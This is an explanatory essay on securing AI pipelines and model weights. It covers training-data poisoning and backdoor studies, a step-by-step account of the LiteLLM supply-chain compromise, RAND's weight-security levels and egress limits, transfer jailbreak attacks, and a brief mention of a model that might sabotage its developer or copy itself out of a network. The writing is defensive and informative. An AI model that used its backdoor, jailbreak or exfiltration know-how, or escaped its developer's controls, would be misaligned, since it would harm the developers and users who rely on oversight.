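An intruder who can only read the insurance company's pipeline can copy the e-mails and the model. With write access, they could edit the labels on the old e-mails, alter the script that cleans them, replace the downloaded base model, or swap the finished weights just before release. They could also loosen the test a new model must pass before the company uses it.

The intruder could relabel 300 of the 200,000 e-mails so that complaints about one repair firm never count as urgent. That is 0.15% of the data, so the model's overall accuracy would hardly change. If the engineers set aside some of the same e-mails for testing, the test labels would contain the same error, and the model would score better for repeating it.

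An edited label is harder to notice than a theft, which often leads to a large transfer, a ransom demand or a stranger using a stolen key. After the edit, the model still works and the log entry looks like routine work. The harm also continues after the company locks the intruder out, because revoking a credential doesn't restore the labels or correct the models trained on them. Engineers have to find the last clean version of the data and retrain from there.

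Someone with write access to a public model repository could affect many more people. In late 2023 Lasso Security, a company that sells AI security products, searched GitHub and Hugging Face for access tokens that users left in public code. VentureBeat's *Hugging Face dodged a cyber-bullet with Lasso Security's help* reported that Lasso found 1,681 exposed tokens and used them to access the accounts of 723 organisations. The tokens of 655 users had write permission. Lasso said it gained full access to the repositories of three well-known language model families, Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia, where an attacker could have replaced the weights. A program that only downloads models doesn't need write permission, so many of these tokens may have had permissions their owners didn't need.

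### How many poisoned documents are enough?

Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples to make a model misbehave. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, rather than a certain percentage of the training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers had often assumed that the attacker needs a certain percentage, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

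The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). A model that learned to associate the trigger with random tokens would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They measured this by comparing how unpredictable each model's output was with and without the trigger.

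One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. A likely explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more does little to teach the model a different response to it.

The researchers also tested fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, which is what the insurance company does. They poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo so that the models would comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data.

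The study did not establish whether 250 documents would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. Its main experiments tested only attacks that make a model produce gibberish, which is easy to measure but less useful to most attackers than a model that writes insecure code on command. The models in those experiments also did not go through the later training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) had already tested whether poisoning lasts through that later training, using a larger amount of poisoned data, 0.1% of the training set. Three of the four kinds of attack had a measurable effect afterward, but the fourth, which was meant to override the model's safety training, did not.

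In both studies the researchers put the poisoned text directly into the training data. An outsider would have to publish it on the web, hope the developer's crawler collected it, and get it past filters that might well remove random strings. Someone with write access to the finished dataset can skip these steps. The results are therefore more relevant to attacks by insiders or people with stolen credentials than to attacks by outsiders who post text on websites.

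### Training clusters open to the internet

Outsiders have been able to access some training clusters without any credentials. Ray, an open-source system maintained by the company Anyscale, runs Python programs across many machines, and AI developers use it to train and run models. Its job interface runs submitted code on the cluster, and for years the interface had no login of its own. Anyscale said this was deliberate because it expected users to run Ray only inside a trusted network.

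Many users expose Ray clusters to the open internet. *ShadowRay* (Oligo Security, 2024) described attacks on these clusters that had been going on since September 2023 and had compromised hundreds of servers. The intruders could reach models, datasets, database passwords and tokens for services such as OpenAI and Hugging Face, and could have altered models during training. The most visible damage was cryptocurrency mining, but intruders who installed miners may have done other damage too.

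In November 2025, Oligo's *ShadowRay 2.0* described a second campaign, in which attackers used compromised clusters to find and infect others. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, although not all were necessarily open to attack. The same month, Ray 2.52 added token authentication, but administrators had to switch it on, so upgrading alone did not secure an exposed cluster. It is safer to require a token and also block outside connections, so that one mistake doesn't open the cluster.

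### Controlling each change

Suppose an engineer at the insurance company wants to correct some labels and change the script that cleans the e-mails. She signs in with her own account, because a log of a shared account would show only that someone on the team made the change. Under the principle of least privilege, she can edit the script and a working copy of the labels, but she can't publish the model or change anyone's permissions.

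She tries out the changes in a development environment. It shares no machines or credentials with the production environment, which trains and runs the real sorter, so a bad package that infects her experiment can't write to the production data. The training job has its own identity and gets a credential that expires when the job ends.

When the new script works, she proposes adding it to the project's protected branch, the version of the code that production uses. GitHub can block direct changes to such a branch and require a colleague's approval. The same approach works for data. The company records the hash of each approved dataset, along with who changed it and why, and the training job rejects any other version. Before approving a new version, a colleague compares it with the last one. If an intruder had altered 300 of 200,000 labels, this comparison would list every change, which would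 be almost impossible to find by looking through the new version alone.

The systems send their logs to a separate account where the engineers and the pipeline's administrators can add entries but not delete them. If the person who made a change could erase the record of it, the logs would help only with honest mistakes. The company can use the logs to find out which models a change affected, although they don't prevent the change.

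### How two-party authorization works

Two-party authorization means the system carries out a sensitive action only after two different people have approved it. The approval has to apply to one exact version of a change. If the author edits the code afterwards, the system must require approval again, or an attacker could get a harmless version approved and then replace it with a harmful one.

Stolen credentials are a greater risk if any two of ten engineers can approve a release than if two particular engineers must approve it. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each year of stealing any given engineer's credentials, and that the thefts are independent. The chance of stealing the credentials of two particular engineers is 0.04%. The chance of stealing those of at least two of the ten is about 1.6%, or 40 times as high.

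An attacker may not need to steal each approver's credentials separately. If one build server holds tokens for both approvers, anyone who breaks into it can give both approvals, and the two-approver rule provides almost no protection. A physical security key, or a device that never leaves the office, avoids this because malware on a server can't copy it.

Someone can usually also switch off the rule requiring two approvals. On GitHub, an organisation's owner can change its branch protection, so one stolen owner account may be enough to defeat the rule. Changes to the rule therefore need two people as well, and owners need a separate account for everyday work. Even a well-designed rule doesn't help if the two people collude, if the second approves without reading, or if an attacker has both accounts, as happened in the LiteLLM attack of October 2026.

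### LiteLLM: a key published in May

After the March 2026 attack, LiteLLM tightened its release process with a private repository for releases, Trusted Publishing, signed container images, and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. In a later attack, the attacker got around these measures by starting with an experimental tool that had little to do with releases.

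LiteLLM itself published the best account of the attack, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026). It reports that someone committed a configuration file to a public repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key to a running copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, which lets AI agents propose code changes on GitHub. The team soon noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

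Overwriting a commit removes it from the visible history, but someone may already have copied it, and GitHub can keep serving the old version to people who know its identifier. Revoking a published key is the only way to make it safe. Automatic expiry would have been a good second defence. A 30-day key would have stopped working in late June, more than three months before the attacker used it. Scanning files for keys before they reached a public repository might have prevented the leak.

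### An owner's token in an experimental tool

On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the master key to get into the Agent Platform. If the platform had accepted connections only from the company's own network, the key alone would probably not have been enough to get in. The platform held the GitHub token that it used to propose changes. This token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full access to every repository.

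The token came from GitHub's command-line program, which issues it after the user completes two-factor authentication, so whoever holds it doesn't face that check again. The token also bypasses the extra confirmation GitHub normally requires for sensitive actions.

Least privilege would have limited the damage most at this point. The platform needed its own account, with permission only to propose changes to a few repositories. The attacker could then have proposed malicious code, but someone else would have had to accept it.

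The attacker used the owner's access to collect more credentials. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that at 22:11 UTC on 10 October, the attacker added code to temporary branches of two repositories, which started automated jobs on LiteLLM's build system. The jobs sent the tokens of two more engineers to an outside address, and the attacker deleted the records of both runs minutes later.

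Dholakia and Jaff had named permanent credentials in the build environment as one cause of the March attack. In October the build system still had access to powerful personal tokens. A pipeline can be set to release its secrets only to jobs on protected branches, so code on a temporary branch gets none. Egress control could also have blocked the transfer to an unfamiliar address. An attacker with an owner's token might have removed a restriction set on GitHub, but that would have given someone another chance to notice.

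Nobody appears to have noticed the attack for more than ten days. Jensen and Wang say the attacker also took tokens for several other internal systems and looked mainly for keys to AI providers' services. An alert for deleted build records could have exposed the attack on the first evening.

### Two identities, one attacker

The attacker first tried to change the release repository through the normal process, so that it would build LiteLLM from a lookalike repository. Branch protection blocked the change because only a few people could approve it and none of them had. The attacker then used the owner's token to disable branch protection and pushed the change directly. A rule that the owner could not change alone would have stopped the attack at this point.

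As a further check, LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer to start a release and the account on the office laptop to approve it. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed this rule to publish bug fixes more often, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another.

The laptop rule would have blocked those two tokens. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove the rule, so keeping it would not have guaranteed safety. They think the attacker used separate identities to avoid leaving conspicuous entries in the audit log. The final approval would withstand a stolen owner account only if it depended on something outside GitHub, such as a publishing credential that exists only on the laptop.

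The pipeline then built and published version 1.107.0 as usual, with a valid signature. According to IT-Administrator, the source code published for that version did not contain the malware, so a user who compared the source with the release would have found a difference.

The main events of 21 October, from The Hacker News and from Jensen and Wang, were:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides branch protection and redirects the release pipeline |
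| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes the malicious version on PyPI |
| 11:46 | It publishes the malicious container images |
| 11:53 | The attacker deletes the records of the release |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI blocks the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the container images |

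Help Net Security reported that the attacker used a third account to delete the records, which left investigators with fewer logs. Copies stored in a separate account would have survived.

### About 49,000 downloads

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) puts the total at about 49,000 downloads from PyPI, citing the security company Wiz. This figure excludes the container images and, like the March total, counts downloads rather than victims.

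The share of users who received the malicious version seems to have been lower than in March. Socket puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 237,000 in the 104 minutes before PyPI blocked the release. The 49,000 downloads would be about 21% of that, compared with PyPI's estimate of 40 to 50% in March. More users may have pinned their dependencies or adopted cooldowns after the first attack. The comparison is rough, because the two estimates rely on different traffic figures and normal traffic varies with the time of day.

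A faster response could have protected many users. PyPI blocked the package 77 minutes after the Upwind researcher reported it. If downloads arrived at an even rate, about 36,000 of the 49,000 came after that report. Jensen and Wang explain that removing the container images took longer because it was early morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to that registry. A project should let only a few people publish releases and always have someone on duty who can withdraw them.

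The malicious release ran its code whenever Python started, as version 1.82.8 had in March. LiteLLM therefore warned affected users not to use even pip until they had deleted the harmful files. The malware searched for cloud credentials and keys to AI services. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing which AI models they could run with stolen Amazon cloud credentials.

### How LiteLLM's explanation changed

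On the day of the attack, LiteLLM at first said it believed the attacker had entered an internal deployment, probably through a recently patched flaw, and had found the GitHub tokens in that deployment's logs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, sometimes included a user's token in text that LiteLLM recorded. The analysis of 23 October later attributed the attack to the unrevoked master key and the token stored in the Agent Platform instead.

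Other teams relying on the first version might have chosen the wrong controls, installing the patch and cleaning their logs while leaving an old key active. Keeping tokens out of logs is still sensible, but it would not have stopped this attack. The later account comes from the company that made the mistakes, though the company describes them specifically and admits that some of the earlier statements were wrong.

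LiteLLM first locked its public registries, removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation, and assumed that the attacker had copied every LiteLLM credential. It then began revoking all of them, including those with no sign of misuse. This is a lot of work, but a single overlooked key had caused the attack.

On 30 October LiteLLM published a post explaining why the measures it took after March had failed and what longer-term changes it was making. It had already replaced the key that signed its container images. It moved to keyless signing in November, but this would not have stopped the October release, because the pipeline itself signed that release for the attacker.

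The release schedule is closer to the cause, because pressure to publish more often had led the team to relax its approval rule. On 2 November, LiteLLM announced schedule changes and a trial of a long-term support version. On 23 November, it reported that the security company Trail of Bits had helped harden the software, with some fixes still to come.

LiteLLM also opened a private registry on 12 November. LiteLLM (2026) says the registry will provide early access to fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities, because attackers can use AI agents to work out a flaw from a public patch before users have upgraded. A stolen owner account is a different danger. A private registry can limit who downloads a release, but if an attacker controls the pipeline that fills the registry, customers will still receive the malicious version.

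## How are model weights kept from theft?

Developers protect model weights by keeping few copies, limiting which people and programs can reach them, and restricting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. They need all of these, because a thief who can't get in over the network might bribe an employee or walk out with a disk. Stopping a state intelligence service takes far more than stopping a criminal gang, so a developer first has to decide which attackers it wants to be able to stop.

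RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but running a stolen model might cost a thief less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief could also use the model without the developer's monitoring or safety restrictions, and the developer could never take it back. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

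None of this matters for a model that its developer publishes, since guarding one copy gains nothing when anyone can download another.

### RAND's five attackers and five levels

The security levels that developers and researchers now refer to come from RAND's report. It lists 38 attack vectors, meaning ways to reach the weights or get closer to them, in nine categories. Some, such as stolen credentials and compromised suppliers, also appeared in the attacks on LiteLLM. Others, such as bribing an employee or training an agent who then applies for a sensitive job, need no hacking. Attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38. Some are cheap, such as plugging in a $180 USB cable that gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

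The researchers then sorted attackers by their resources into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level for each. Every level includes the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of the controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks (OC1) | Multifactor login, regular updates, access logs |
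| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Encrypted weights on servers only, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | A few central copies, hardened interfaces, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups (OC4) | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
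| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

From SL3 upwards, RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 needs two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight, because a state attacker may know of flaws that nobody else has discovered.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to decide which controls belong at each security level. They scored each attack vector from 1 to 5 for each attacker capacity, based on how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 protection. A score above 1 meant the matching security level had to defend against that vector. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weakest kinds of attacker but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company concerned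 only about criminals could ignore them.

The scores are rough averages of expert opinion from 2024, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. They largely agreed about weaker attackers and about SL1 and SL2, but disagreed about the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Secrecy makes such attacks harder to judge, as many national security experts told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND offers its lists as a starting point for security teams and did not test them on real systems.

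### Fewer copies, fewer people, fewer programs

Protecting the main server doesn't stop someone from stealing a forgotten copy on a researcher's laptop. At SL2, the weights therefore stay on servers, and administrators either block unauthorised copies or regularly search the network for them. At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and employees can't create another copy on their own.

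RAND also suggests limits on the number of people with each kind of access. At SL3, up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights with restricted output, 50 could work with them freely on an isolated network, and 20 could make copies. Some of the experts said that weights can't be secure unless at most a few dozen people can reach them, while others called such a reduction unnecessary or impractical.

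Two-party authorization then makes each of these people ask a colleague before using the most sensitive permissions.

A software allowlist lets a computer run only approved programs, so malware that arrives as a new program doesn't start. It protects less against a malicious library, which runs inside an approved program such as Python.

At SL4, RAND wants a thorough security review of every application on machines with access to the weights. It expects popular machine learning platforms to fail a strict review because they have so many dependencies. A developer would have to put a great deal of work into securing them or build its own replacements.

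Developers can also set up a honeypot, a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has a reason to access. Any attempt to read the copy raises an alarm. RAND includes honeypots in SL3, although many of the experts it consulted thought they were ineffective.

### Using the weights without reading them

People who ask a model questions don't need its weights, and most researchers don't need to read the whole weight file. A hardened interface lets people use the weights for their work while making the weights hard to copy. RAND describes three kinds of hardened interface for SL3.

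The first offers only a few functions that the security team has checked. A public service, for example, accepts text and returns text. These functions need careful design because even one that looks harmless can leak all the weights. If a function returns the single weight at a given position, an engineer could call it in a loop to collect them all.

The second lets trusted researchers run any code on a machine that releases very little data. RAND gives the example of a server limited to 400 KB of output an hour, which is about 110 bytes a second (RAND's conversion, 100 bits a second, is too low). At that rate, the server could release 3.5 GB in a year, or 0.35% of a 1 TB model.

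RAND also suggests a monthly quota of 1 GB per researcher and a maximum of 50 accounts. One researcher would need 83 years to copy a 1 TB model. But 50 full quotas add up to 600 GB a year, or 60% of the model, well above the 1% a year that RAND elsewhere suggests as a ceiling for all output combined. An attacker would need to control every account to copy that much, which is unlikely, but a developer should still set the limit on total output.

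The third kind is a locked room. Engineers can do anything with the weights on computers that have no network connection or working USB ports, and guards stop electronic devices from going in or out. This suits unusual research best but costs more and is hard to extend to many people. RAND notes that many tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights and fit none of the three kinds.

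### Protecting weights while a chip uses them

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit. But a chip normally has to decrypt the weights before calculating with them, and anyone who controls the machine at that moment may be able to copy them from memory.

Confidential computing aims to prevent the theft of weights by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that even the machine's administrator can't read. The chip first proves with a signature that it is genuine and runs approved software, a step called attestation. The encrypted weights then enter the protected area, which holds the only key to them. Inside, the chip runs only code that the developer has audited and signed, and that code releases only the model's answers.

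RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step. But in mid-2024, the versions for AI chips were not ready for everyday use and did not protect against hardware tampering.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, reports that some of these gaps remain. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on a protected area in the server's main processor, so the AI chip can't protect the weights by itself. Commercial chipmakers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to withstand.

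An attacker might also combine permitted operations that are safe separately but leak data together. A research design called Ascend-CC addresses this by checking the sequence of tasks as well as each task. A developer could instead allow only a small set of operations that it has verified in combination. This approach needs no help from the chip maker but makes the software harder to write.

### How long would it take to copy the weights?

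Egress control limits what data, or how much of it, can leave a protected network. It works unusually well for weights because the file is so large, whereas a thief can steal a password in seconds over almost any connection. Copying 1 TB of weights takes under 14 minutes over an unrestricted 10 Gbit/s connection, but about 9 days at 10 Mbit/s and about 93 days at 1 Mbit/s.

A thief may not need the whole file of model weights. If the developer stores each weight in 16 bits, a 4-bit copy takes a quarter of the space and still performs reasonably well. Many large models also consist of specialised parts, some of which might be dangerous alone. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size of a model is at most a tenth of its actual size.

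The table shows how this affects the time needed. The last column uses RAND's example limit for SL4, which allows data equal to 5% of the model's size to leave each year, or about 13 kilobits per second for a 1 TB model.

| Amount to copy | At 10 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At RAND's SL4 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 1 TB | 9 days | 93 days | 20 years |
| 4-bit copy, 250 GB | 2.3 days | 23 days | 5 years |
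| A tenth of the model, 100 GB | 22 hours | 9 days | 2 years |

Whether a limit is low enough depends on how quickly the developer notices the theft. LiteLLM's attacker went unnoticed for ten days, which is long enough to copy 1 TB at 10 Mbit/s. RAND says that most of the persistent, skilled groups typical of state attacks stay hidden for years, so even a 93-day delay may be too short against them.

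An attacker can also use several channels at once. Ten connections limited to 1 Mbit/s each can carry 10 Mbit/s together, and someone who controls servers in ten data centres could copy a different tenth of the file from each. The limit therefore has to cover the combined rate of all channels. At SL4, RAND wants the hardware to enforce it, for example through cables that can't carry more, because an intruder may be able to change a software setting.

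Legitimate traffic makes a low limit on outgoing data hard to apply. If a public service sends its users 100 Mbit/s of answers, an attacker who hides data in 1% of that traffic has a 1 Mbit/s channel, which might never set off an alarm for unusual volumes. RAND's SL4 limit would prevent a channel that fast, but it would also allow only about 400 tokens a second, assuming four bytes per token. That might be enough for one server, but a data centre serving the public would need far more.

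The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about output limits. Some called them extremely useful and said they needn't interfere much with normal work, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. Both views could be right for different systems, since a strict limit is workable for a research cluster that sends out a few results a day but not for a popular chatbot. Output limits don't stop someone from stealing a disk that holds the weights, or a customer from training an imitation on the model's answers.

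### What Anthropic says it does

RAND observed in 2024 that AI companies' published safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, called for stronger security for riskier models but did not yet set out concrete security plans. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gave more detail. Anthropic applied these ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It described the step as a precaution, as it had not established that the model needed them.

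ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and differs from RAND's SL3. Under ASL-3, Anthropic commits to a high degree of protection against most attempts to steal the weights, including those by criminal groups, terrorists and corporate espionage teams. The level excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 makes no such exception for insiders, so Anthropic's level is narrower for the employees who could do the most harm.

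Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls. To access the weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically. Company computers run only approved programs. About 5.2% of employees worked in security or related roles, close to RAND's recommended minimum for SL3, which is 5% of staff or two dozen people, whichever is more.

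Anthropic described most of these controls as established practice elsewhere, but said its egress limits, which cap how fast data can leave its systems, were more specific to AI. It called the limits preliminary and did not publish the rate. Over time it expected to lower them until a thief would find it very hard to copy the weights before anyone noticed. Setting the limits had already forced the company to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also helped it detect attacks.

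The number of controls shows little about their strength, and outsiders can't check most of them. But Anthropic said that auditors had suggested important improvements to its early design, and it listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next tasks. Both statements suggest that the protections had gaps when ASL-3 began.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic says it will keep protections at least as rigorous as these, but can't promise any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, but the public version doesn't include the full list. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own.

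The roadmap also shows that Anthropic changed its mind about isolated networks. In May 2026, it doubted that they would be feasible within one or two years, when it thought very powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated systems soon. The prototypes show that staff can work in such an environment, but they provide little evidence about whether a determined intruder could get in, because Anthropic had put little effort into matching physical security.

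A second project checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which would reveal if someone had secretly swapped or altered the model. As part of this project, Anthropic began signing all of its internal token traffic, and it has found one harmless error this way so far. Anthropic's Risk Reports examine whether the models might carry out sabotage themselves. The company considers the risk of a catastrophe from such sabotage very low but not negligible.

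### Do a cloud provider's staff count as insiders?

A developer that rents computers also has to trust the company that owns them. Habryka argued on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic was probably violating version 2.2 of its policy, the version in force when ASL-3 began.

Anthropic's policy promised protection from corporate espionage teams, a promise Habryka thought the company probably couldn't keep. Claude's weights run in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, he reasoned, its employees would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and a competent team could extract the weights. He put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%, and did not call Anthropic's decision reckless.

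Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied without exception in every environment, including the cloud. According to Habryka, Clinton later pointed to an update of 14 May that had excluded sophisticated insiders. Another commenter from Anthropic also said the threat was outside the policy's scope. This commenter took "insiders" to include people at partner companies with authorised access, and doubted that cloud executives would approve such a theft.

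Habryka has the better argument on the wording. The policy defines the kinds of insider in a footnote to the words "internal employees", which few readers would apply to Amazon's staff. The Anthropic commenter also conceded that they had taken sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights, and was unsure why the policy instead referred to access to "systems that process model weights". On the commenter's reading, a data centre manager without that authorisation isn't a sophisticated insider, so the exception wouldn't apply to him. The commenter promised to argue for clearer wording in the next version.

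One participant said that Amazon's Nitro system gives Amazon's staff no way to read customers' data, not even an administrator account, and that the security company NCC Group had examined the design and found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that people with free access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it. He also cited an Anthropic paper on what data centres would need to resist physical attacks, and took it as a sign that they did not yet meet that standard.

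The evidence about Nitro is a good answer to the risk of a curious or bribed administrator, but it is less reassuring about a team that has its employer's support and time to take servers apart, particularly if the AI chips can't withstand physical attacks. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence that a cloud company had tried this, and the criminal penalties give executives a strong reason not to. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet its storage requirements for SL4.

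Another comment raised the problem of stolen credentials. Outside criminals often take over an employee's account, as LiteLLM's attacker did. If the policy excludes everyone who can access the systems that hold the weights, and that group includes many engineers, it is hard to see how Anthropic could be well protected against criminals who steal those engineers' credentials. Two-party authorization reduces this risk.

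### Preparing for the strongest attackers

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its March 2026 draft standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, although being listed as a contributor doesn't imply endorsement.

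Thiergart and colleagues deal first with the measures that take longest to prepare. A company can change its password rules in a week, but it can't quickly shield a finished data centre or vet hundreds of employees. Security features in chips also take years to develop, and customers can influence them only before the design is complete. Developers who start on these measures now would keep the option of switching to SL5 within six months of deciding they need it.

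The draft describes a network with no connection to the outside world, in which the weights sit in even more isolated areas called weight enclaves. Only signed and tested code can run in an enclave, so engineers can't experiment interactively. Hardware limits how much data can leave. Each enclave occupies a single site, in an area without windows or wireless devices, where shielding stops radio signals from escaping. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is inside.

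Large amounts of data would have to move between enclaves on encrypted disks, which may make it impossible to train one model across several sites. To stay within the limit on outgoing data, an enclave could delete the model's intermediate reasoning and release only its conclusions.

Such a network can't serve the public. The draft is mainly for a company whose AI does much of its own research. It assumes that using the model internally would then be worth more than selling access to it. The draft also treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the network as a kind of insider. Most of the barriers would also help against such a model, but the draft leaves specific measures to later versions.

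The paper acknowledges that parts of its plan may not work. It leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether two encryption devices from different suppliers can protect a long-distance link against attack by a state. The plan also requires reliable detection of harmful training data, which is still an unsolved research problem.

Timing may be a bigger problem. Anthropic wrote in its roadmap that AI could plausibly do the work of large research teams as early as 2027. If that happens, the models that SL5 is meant to protect would exist at least a year before anyone could provide that protection.

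### Why know-how is harder to confine

A competitor can also gain a great deal by learning how a developer makes its models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's framework to the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. They identify 44 attack vectors and propose five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5.

Egress control is possible for model weights because they are large, but insights such as a new training method are much smaller. A two-page description of a method contains about 40,000 bits, which would take 0.04 seconds to send over a 1 Mbit/s connection and only about three seconds under RAND's SL4 limit. A thief may not need a connection, because some insights fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, and a visitor could read others from a screen.

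A developer can restrict access to the file of model weights and still let people use the model through an interface. A research insight is harder to protect because researchers have to understand it to use it, so it spreads through code, messages, meeting notes and experimental results. Researchers who leave for another company also remember the insight, and nobody can revoke that knowledge.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore build their levels around compartmentalization, dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. One team might know how the company selects its training data, and another how it adjusts the training run. Someone who bribed a person on the first team would learn only half the method. The two lowest levels mostly extend ordinary company security, and ISL3 adds formal classification of secrets. At ISL4 and ISL5, researchers might have to work in isolated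 buildings and accept limits on travel, remote work and whom they talk to.

The framework leaves each company to decide which insights deserve this treatment. A thief can use stolen weights almost immediately, but still needs chips, data and money to train a model with a stolen method. The method may keep its value for longer, however, because the thief can apply it to every model they train afterwards.

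## How do developers limit who can use a model?

Developers usually keep the weights on their own servers and offer the model as a service. The service checks who is asking, limits how much each user can send, and returns only part of what the model computes. These limits stop casual misuse and make attacks harder. But every answer reveals something about the model, and someone with enough accounts can collect many answers despite the limits.

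### What each kind of access allows

White-box access means the attacker has the weights and can follow every step of the calculation. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Some services return the model's probabilities, while others return only a label or text.

| Access | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Every number in the model | Calculate gradients, test attacks in private, retrain the model |
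| Queries with probabilities | A score for each possible answer | Measure the effect of small changes, copy simple models |
| Queries with text or labels only | The final answer | Use trial and error, train an imitation |
| None | Nothing | Prepare an attack on a similar model and send it blind |

Suppose a customer wants the insurance company's sorter to treat all his e-mails as urgent. If he had the weights, he could calculate the gradient, which shows how much a slight change to each number in the input would change the urgency score. This takes only a few times as much computing as producing one ordinary answer.

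An attacker without the weights could estimate the gradient by changing one input number at a time and measuring how the probability changes. This takes one query for each number, plus one for the original input. A 224-by-224-pixel colour picture contains 150,528 numbers, so the attacker would need about 150,000 queries to estimate what someone with the weights could compute in one calculation. Better methods need fewer queries, but still far more than one.

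If the service returns only labels, most small changes to the input have no visible effect. The answer stays "not urgent" until it suddenly flips, and the attacker has to search for that point. Text is harder to attack than pictures because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, as a pixel can. The attacker can still use the gradient to choose which replacement words to try.

### Attacks that transfer from open models

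An attacker who lacks a model's weights can often attack it using another model's weights, in what researchers call a transfer attack. Models trained on similar data tend to have similar weaknesses, so an input designed to fool one may also fool the other.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues showed that attacks developed on openly available chatbots can also work on closed ones. They used the gradients of open models, mainly from the Vicuna family, to find strings of text that made a model comply with harmful requests, then tried the strings on closed models. At least one of several strings worked for more than 80% of the test requests to GPT-3.5 and about half of those to GPT-4, but only about 2% of those to Claude 2.

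Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which may explain why the attack transferred so well to OpenAI's models. The results show that hiding a model's weights gives less protection when a closely related model is public. All the models tested are now out of date, so the results don't measure how well current ones would resist.

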